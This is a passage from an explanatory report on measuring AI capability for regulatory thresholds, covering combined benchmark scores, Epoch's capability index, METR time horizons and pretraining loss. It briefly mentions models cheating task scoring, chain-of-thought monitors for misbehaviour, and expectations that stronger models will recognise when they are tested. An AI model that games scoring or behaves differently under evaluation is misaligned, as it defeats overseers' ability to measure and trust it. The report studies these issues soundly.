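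Because the weights are so similar, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler method, which is to scale every benchmark from 0 to 1 and either take the average or let the regulator set the weights according to what it considers important. They think this would lose very little accuracy, and recommend it if the regulator wants a method that a wide audience can follow. The public could also debate the regulator's choice of weights more easily than PCA weights, which reflect how the models in the table differ.

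### GPT-4o, Mistral Large and a gap of about three questions

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. They called the choice arbitrary, and by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices. The next model below GPT-4o in their ranking is Mistral Large 2411, from the French company Mistral. The table shows how the formula produces the two scores.

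| | Weight | GPT-4o result | Contribution | Mistral Large result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 | 0.697 | 1.81 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 | 0.419 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 | 0.556 | 1.28 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 | 0.866 | 1.71 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total, before rounding the rows | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

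Using unrounded weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues report scores of 0.993 for GPT-4o and 0.942 for Mistral Large. Mistral Large scores eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but slightly lower on the other three tests, and it falls 0.051 below the threshold. Under the proposal, GPT-4o would count as having high-impact capabilities, but Mistral Large would not.

Mistral Large fell 0.051 short of the threshold. Dividing that gap by the weight of GPQA-diamond gives about 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points on that benchmark. This is slightly more than three of its 198 questions, so four more correct answers would have put the model over the threshold.

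Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the similar questions that its makers could have written. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than twice the gap. Larger benchmarks reduce this error, but according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, a two-point difference is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

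A regulator can reduce the error by running the test several times, which removes some of the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's worked examples, the three runs that Hobbhahn and colleagues require would cut the standard error by about a quarter. Comparing the two models question by question also reduces the error, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Under the example's assumptions, using both methods would still leave an error of more than two points on GPQA-diamond.

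With a single run, GPQA-diamond and HumanEval alone contribute a standard error of about 0.12 to GPT-4o's combined score. A margin of two standard errors on either side of the threshold would include three other models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B above the threshold, and Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini below it. The proposal has no such margin, but a rule could require further tests for models within one, so that their legal class doesn't depend on a few questions.

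Larger differences in score are more informative, and some contradict the compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's limit but scores only 0.523. Qwen2.5-72B is below the limit but scores 1.108, almost 0.6 higher. If the results are right, classifying by score instead of compute would reverse the legal position of both models. Under recital 111, benchmarks should supplement compute in cases like this.

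### A three-step screen

Hobbhahn and colleagues add a screening step to avoid wasting money on full testing of models that are obviously far behind the leaders. The percentages are illustrative.

1. The provider tests the model on MMLU-Pro, as most already do. A model that scores below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, which are cheap to run. Testing stops for models below 40% on the former and 45% on the latter.
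3. The provider runs the other benchmarks, including the expensive agent tasks, and calculates the combined score.

Applied to the 33 models in the example, the first step would remove 19. It is unclear whether the second step removes models that fail either of its two tests or only those that fail both. If failing one is enough for removal, 11 models go on to the third step. If a model has to fail both, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus also go on, making 13. Either way, all nine models that equal or exceed GPT-4o's score reach the third step, so in this example the screening saves work without changing the result.

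Whether failing one test is enough to end the process could change the result for a more uneven model. A hypothetical model that scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 90% on GPQA-diamond, 40% on MATH-level-5 and 80% on HumanEval would get about 2.15 from the formula, more than twice GPT-4o's score. But if one failure is enough, its weak mathematics would end the process at the second step, even though it has far more scientific knowledge than any model in the table. Regulators who worry about biological or chemical weapons would probably want to look at such a model.

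### How DeepSeek-R1 came 31st

The most serious error in the example is the score for DeepSeek-R1, which ranked 31st of the 33 models at −2.658, behind small models that were clearly much weaker. R1 reasons at length, and in these tests it repeatedly reached the output length limit before giving an answer, which was marked as wrong.

DeepSeek's own results, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), look as if they came from a different model:

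| | Result in the JRC example | Result reported by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 49.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA-diamond | 7.1% | 71.5% |

With 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, R1 would have failed the first step of the screen, and the regulator would have presumed that it lacked high-impact capabilities without requiring another test. With DeepSeek's figures for these two benchmarks, R1 would have needed only a little over 40% on each of the other two to match GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported 97.3% on a different selection of problems from the same mathematics benchmark.

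Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the set-up for R1 "was broken" and warn that the table may contain similar cases they haven't found. It very probably does. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored below 3% on three of the tests but 80.5% on HumanEval. Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, is listed at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. These rows also affect the other models' scores, because the averages, standard deviations and weights in the formula are all calculated from the same table.

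Some of the errors would be easy to catch. Random guessing gives about 25% on GPQA-diamond, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain R1's 7.1%. A regulator could treat any result far below chance as invalid and ask providers to report how many questions went unanswered. It would also need to specify how much text a model may write, because the proposed procedure covers the prompt style, randomness and number of runs, but not the output limit, which caused R1's low score.

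A technical fault in a test almost always lowers a model's score, so in a system like this one, faults will tend to leave capable models unidentified. The risk is greatest for new kinds of model that existing test software handles badly, and these are often the models a regulator most needs to examine. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against providers who lower their scores on purpose, but R1 scored low by accident, in tests run by people who had no reason to want a low score.

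### How stable is the ranking?

In the example, the first component explains 69% of the variation, the second 18% and the third 6%. By the earlier formula, 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between the four benchmarks. The first component would explain 25% if the tests were unrelated, and Ruan and colleagues found nearly 80%. Later analyses of other models and tests have produced both higher and lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for instance, reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

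Hobbhahn and colleagues then checked whether the ranking stays the same when the data change. They measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on the order of every pair of models. It equals 1 if all pairs keep their order, 0 if half are reversed, and −1 if all are reversed.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 |
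| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.818 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed at random | 0.993 |
| 20 models removed | 0.978 |
| 30 models removed | 0.813 |

The paper gives two values for noise of 10 points, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only 0.8182 is possible for 33 models without ties, because it corresponds to exactly 48 reversed pairs out of 528. The figures for removed models are averages over 100 random draws.

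The study concludes from these results that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but it also describes its robustness analysis as preliminary, with known issues, and calls for a more rigorous one. The more cautious description is better for several reasons.

The amounts of noise tested are not especially large. The paper describes them as big perturbations, but the smallest is less than the standard error on GPQA-diamond, which is 3.5 points.

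Kendall's tau also gives equal weight to every pair of models, including pairs so far apart that no plausible error could reverse them, but classification depends on the few models near the threshold. With noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark and the weights held fixed, GPT-4o and Mistral Large would swap places nearly 40% of the time, even though the overall ranking has a tau of 0.966.

The tests that remove benchmarks or models have a different weakness, which is that much of the stability they show is to be expected. Removing one benchmark leaves the results from the other three unchanged, and benchmarks generally agree with one another. Across a larger collection, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different types and 0.79 between those of the same type. Removing models changes only the weights, and when benchmarks are this closely correlated, almost any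 set of positive weights ranks the models similarly. The results therefore support the simple average at least as much as they support PCA.

### Does the score measure the right thing?

A ranking can be stable without measuring what its users want to know. For example, ranking people by a combination of height, arm span and shoe size would give much the same order if one measurement were dropped, but it would be a poor way to choose a swimming team. Used for that purpose, the ranking would have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

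Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the score reflects something deeper than the four tests, because machine-learning systems that do better than others on one benchmark tend to do better on other benchmarks too. A direct check would fix the weights and test whether the score predicts results on tasks not used to compute it. Ruan and colleagues ran checks of this kind on their own measures, which used three components and different benchmarks, but Hobbhahn and colleagues ran none on their single score. Their example also leaves out both agent benchmarks, so it provides no evidence that the ability to work independently over many steps belongs on the same scale as answering exam questions.

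They acknowledge most of these limits, calling the data a proof of concept and saying that a real system would have to be "significantly more rigorous". They also say that nobody has fully shown how to interpret the PCA score, and that its generality depends on the models and benchmarks used, both of which change quickly. For example, the first component of a basket containing only mathematics tests would measure mathematical ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) illustrates how much depends on the selection. It finds a first component that explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but in another comparison it finds almost no correlation (r = 0.04) between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which are both in the JRC basket.

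Another possibility is that the first component mainly reflects model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied Ruan and colleagues' method to 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning tasks. The first component explained at least 73% of the variation in every case. In a typical case, the number of parameters accounted for about 53% of the variation in models' scores on that component, although size was not an input to the analysis. Kearns concludes that the component is a stand-in for scale rather than a capability.

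Compute already reflects model size, but size explains only 53% of the differences in benchmark scores, so a score can add information to a compute threshold. In the JRC example, a model with 72 billion parameters scores higher than one with 405 billion. It is unclear whether a better scoring method is available. Kearns's alternative, which separates size from capability and allows for measurement error, predicted results on unseen tasks somewhat more accurately on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

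Even a component unrelated to size would not prove that models have one general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the pattern. A single ability may underlie performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark results would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for separate abilities in its own data, where Anthropic's Claude models do better on agent tasks, and worse on advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest.

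The distinction matters for a threshold. If one ability drives performance on all tests, a high score on a few general ones is a reasonable warning about untested skills, such as helping to design a pathogen. If abilities are separate, the warning holds only while developers keep improving all of them together. A company that concentrated on biology could build a model that excelled in that field but scored below GPT-4o on a set of general knowledge, mathematics and programming tests.

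## How can capabilities be compared when the benchmarks keep changing?

The combined score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose works only while every model is tested on the same benchmarks. If the regulator replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one, it has no results for older models on the new benchmark. Developers may have withdrawn some of those models, possibly including the reference model, so nobody outside the developer can test them.

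Even at a single moment, few models have been tested on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 results that a complete table would hold. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, but the paper's method works despite the gaps. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

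### One scale for models and tests

Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, so that 60% on a hard paper can count for more than 80% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks. They assume that each model m has a single capability, C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is

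score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that level all score close to 0%, and models far above it all score close to 100%.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

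| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply when their capability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. A regulator who wants a test to last would prefer one with a shallow slope, where scores rise gradually with capability, even though it measures any one model less precisely.

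Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the predicted scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by ten, or if they all doubled while the slopes halved. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, much as the Celsius scale is defined by two fixed temperatures. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

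### Two models with no test in common

Suppose that model A, from 2023, took only an old benchmark and scored 50%, while model B, from 2026, took only a new benchmark and also scored 50%. A third model, M, took both, scoring 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. For simplicity, assume that both benchmarks have a known slope of 0.1.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark on which it scores p:

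C_m − D_b = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α_b

1. A's score of 50% puts it level with the old benchmark.
2. M's 88% puts it ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1, or about 20 points, above the old benchmark.
3. M's 27% puts it about 10 points below the new benchmark, which must therefore be 30 points harder than the old one.
4. B's 50% puts it level with the new benchmark, so it is 30 points above A.

If the convention places A at 120, then M is at 140 and B at 150, although A and B had the same score and never took the same test.

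The comparison depends entirely on M. If M had seen some of the old questions during training and scored 92% instead of 88%, B's lead over A would grow by 4.5 points, even though A's and B's own scores stayed the same. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, which reduces the effect of such errors. The index also needs those extra models to estimate the slopes, which this example took as known.

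### How much does one number capture?

The formula reproduces the scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. However, they measured this on the same data they used to fit the curves, so it is weak evidence that the index would predict new results.

A better check used METR's time horizon, a separate measure (explained below) based on the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the index and the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA-diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. One mathematics benchmark explained 97%, but only about ten models had results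 for it. This is evidence that the index has predictive validity, although it predicted performance on more tests, many of them in programming, rather than effects in the world.

Small differences between models are much less reliable. The table lists some of Epoch AI's published values for models released up to December 2025, including four from the JRC example.

| Model | Index value | Uncertainty interval |
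|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.3 | 119.8–131.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024) | 128.3 | 119.5–130.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 127.7 | 114.7–131.0 |

The top three models are clearly separated from the bottom four. But GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which the JRC example put on opposite sides of its threshold, are less than 0.1 apart on this index, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The index allows models to be compared despite missing test results, but it does not reliably separate models with such close scores.

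The method also needs tests of the right difficulty. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information about capability. Such tests can be scarce for the newest models. While almost every model fails a new benchmark, its difficulty is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. A regulator would still have to keep commissioning harder tests, but could introduce them without restarting the scale.

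Because the fit uses whole benchmarks rather than single questions, splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though no question had changed. The choice of benchmarks also affects a model's score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index from mathematics or software benchmarks alone, and a model can score 160 on the mathematics version but 155 overall. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for a cybersecurity version because the general index contained almost none on that subject.

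Another response is to replace the single score with several. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the data with separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution from the others, so the extra detail makes the result less stable.

### The speed-up of 2024

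Because the index covers several years, it can show whether progress has changed pace. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and compared how well one straight line and two joined lines fit their scores. The best fit had a break in April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 points a year after it.

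The 90% confidence intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it, which puts the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. The break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis uses only 17 records, and Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve against the two lines. False alarms are also a general risk. When Ho and colleagues ran their own detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

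Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and judging each curve mainly by how well it predicted the following six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index itself, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index built from mathematics problems. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. The study gives no confidence interval for that ratio, and several other accelerating curves fitted each measure almost as well.

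The fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

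If a rule is based on a reference model, the reference goes out of date sooner when the leading models improve faster. A reference that matched the leaders when the regulator chose it would be 8 points behind after a year if they improved by 8 points a year, or 15 points behind if they improved by 15. At the faster pace, the regulator would have to replace it almost twice as often to keep the gap within the same limit.

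### Indices inside the companies

In 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview. It wanted to see whether its models were improving faster than before. Anthropic fitted the index to results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own.

Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had followed a line rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only about 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error. Depending on where Anthropic placed the break, the trend after it was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as before. The range is wide partly because the trend has few points and partly because most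 of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so they helped little in estimating its score.

Later values have similar margins of error. In July 2026 Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, with an interval of 157.3 to 165.4. It called the two statistically indistinguishable.

Opus 5's score of 162.1 on Anthropic's index cannot be compared directly with the 154.0 that Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro. Both indices set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but they use different benchmarks, and a point on one may not be worth the same as a point on the other. Anthropic warns that only a few models and tests link its internal results to the public ones, so an error in those links could shift the scores of all its models relative to everyone else's. It also says that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make Mythos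 Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic refits the whole dataset for each release, so two of its reports can give the same model slightly different scores.

Google DeepMind, which funded the original study, also had an internal index in 2026. Its values would be no easier to compare with Anthropic's, since each company chooses its own tests. To use a private index in a notification to the Commission, a provider would have to run the reference model on the same private tests as its own model and include both in one fit. The Commission would also need the results on each benchmark, because the provider could otherwise choose the tests that gave the answer it wanted.

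### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human, rather than in abstract points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

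METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times with tools, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

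probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The equation closely resembles the one used for the index. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, rather than inferring it from other models' scores.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed on some and fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

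METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. The new estimates show how much a model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Confidence interval for the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
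| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its tasks, although the model had not changed. Under a law with a three-hour threshold, the revision would have moved GPT-5 into the regulated class. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR corrected another error in its calculations in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat from these.

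Time horizons are least reliable for long tasks. METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how errors in those times affect the results. One correction would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure still saturates when the tasks run out, even though human time has no maximum.

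Another objection to using time as the scale is that long tasks need different skills as well as more work. METR's definition partly supports this. Under it, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and longer times apply only to work that can't easily be divided, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Such work requires keeping track of earlier attempts and changing plans, which a five-minute task hardly tests. A rise from five minutes to an hour may therefore reflect a different kind of improvement from a rise from one day to a week.

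However, success could also fall with task length simply because longer tasks give a model more chances to make a fatal mistake. If that risk were constant for each minute of human work, a model that succeeded on half of all two-hour tasks would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, even if the longer tasks required no new skills. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from success rates alone. The difference matters little for a threshold within the range that METR has tested, but it matters a great deal for forecasts beyond that range, where a missing skill could stop progress or a new one could speed it up.

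A horizon is also specific to a type of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The human times it uses are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who already knows the project. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace five hours of an experienced professional's work.

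### Does a point have a fixed size?

On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, a difference of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far ahead the winner was. Critics of capability scales argue that these scales may be only ordinal, in which case a ten-point difference would not correspond to a fixed difference in capability.

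Epoch AI treats its index as linear: in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula does give ten points a definite meaning. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, they always multiply the odds of success by about 2.7, for example by raising the expected score from 50% to 73%. But this meaning comes from the logistic formula, and the same results fit other scales equally well. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. Suppose an analyst made a new scale that doubles every 5 points:

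| Epoch index | New scale |
|---|---|
| 130 | 1 |
| 140 | 4 |
| 150 | 16 |

The second ten-point step is now four times as large as the first. Once the formula is rewritten to match, the new scale still predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could show which spacing is right.

This weakens claims about pace. Progress that is steady on the Epoch index accelerates on the new scale, and the 2024 speed-up could disappear on a scale that compressed the upper end. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the jump to Mythos Preview, converts score gains into time. Such conversions are also affected, because they extend an earlier straight line that would be curved on another scale. Comparisons in points between models with equal pretraining loss have the same weakness.

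A cut-off set by a reference model depends only on the order of the models, not on the spacing between their scores. Stretching the scale changes neither that order nor the estimated probability that a model ranks above the reference model. A margin for close cases could therefore cover models with a probability between, say, 10% and 90%, without assuming anything about the size of a point. A rule that covered every model within ten points of the leader would depend on the spacing, but the regulator could replace it with one that covered every model at least as capable as the best of a year earlier.

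The legal text should then name the reference model rather than a number. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two models that fix its scale, and a model's score can shift when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model. A threshold of 150 could therefore change in meaning without any decision by the regulator. "At least as capable as GPT-5" would keep its meaning better, as long as each decision compared the two models using scores from the same statistical fit.

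Even the ranking of models depends on which tests go into the index. Opus 5 scores nominally 0.8 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. But when Anthropic tested whether the two models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. A cut-off at Opus 5's index score would therefore exclude the model that did better on this test.

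## Can pretraining loss serve as the indicator?

Every capability index depends on which tests its makers include. Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text, requires no test questions, only a body of text. Developers measure it at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and other later stages. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a yardstick for all the leading developers, and Anthropic replied less than two weeks later. Both companies were discussing how to pace AI development. Much of the evidence from their exchange counts against using pretraining loss for a different purpose, helping a regulator identify the most capable models.

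### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its loss, a developer runs it through real text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually followed, and averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. The full name of this quantity is cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L. Suppose the text has only four tokens:

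| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average | | 1.15 |

The loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. If it assigned zero probability to a token that then appeared, both would be infinite. OpenAI publishes its results as "log-perplexity", another name for the loss.

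### Between compute and benchmarks

Loss is a property of the trained model, so it reflects improvements that a compute total does not. If a developer finds better data or a better design and trains with the same compute as before, the loss falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

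Loss also stays useful longer than a set of benchmark questions, because even a very good model can still get a little better at predicting ordinary text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Another advantage of loss is that developers can forecast it before a large run begins, by applying scaling laws to smaller runs. This would suit the EU procedure, in which a provider may have to notify the Commission before such a run. The forecast would rest on a much smoother relationship than a forecast of benchmark scores. Loss also helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is why *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, calls it an excellent research tool.

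However, average loss can obscure differences in capability because it weights every token equally. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, of which ten contain the difficult step and the rest are routine. If the probability a model assigns to each of those ten rises from 10% to 50%, the loss falls by about 0.016. It falls by nearly the same amount if the probability of each routine token rises from 95% to 96.6%. The same drop in loss can therefore reflect either a large improvement on the difficult step or slightly better prediction of punctuation and variable names.

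### What Pachocki proposed

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the claim that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one quarter takes two, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. If Pachocki is right, progress in compression is the main source of new abilities, and measuring compression should give warning of them even when nobody has written a test for them.

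To support the proposal, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss at the end of pretraining, on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Publishing these losses gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

The central idea is a series of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

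In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be or whether developers are testing for them. Pachocki also expects that, at that level, existing auditing methods will work less well and models will be better at recognising when they are being tested. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model would give the correct token a geometric mean probability of 50%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o.

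Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- It is difficult to compare values across laboratories.
- The measure is detached from evaluations that a developer could act on.
- It doesn't account for advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

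A pretraining loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any particular ability, such as finding a software vulnerability, so it doesn't indicate which safeguards a model needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

Because the loss floor (the constant E in the scaling law described earlier) is unknown, it is hard to judge how much a given improvement means. If E were 0.60 for OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the reducible error that remained, but only a twentieth if E were 0.30. A limit set at round intervals of loss could therefore allow small improvements at one stage and very large ones later.

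### The break in February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined lines to OpenAI's 13 loss values, which do not lie on a single straight line. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell by roughly 0.08 in the years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. METR left out of the fit an internal OpenAI model that, Mowshowitz notes, is ahead of GPT-6.2, the best of the released models, by a further clear margin.

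At the new rate, the loss would reach Pachocki's range much sooner. If the loss was about 0.90, near GPT-4o's value, in February 2026, it would fall to 0.70 around May 2027. At the old rate, this would have taken nine years.

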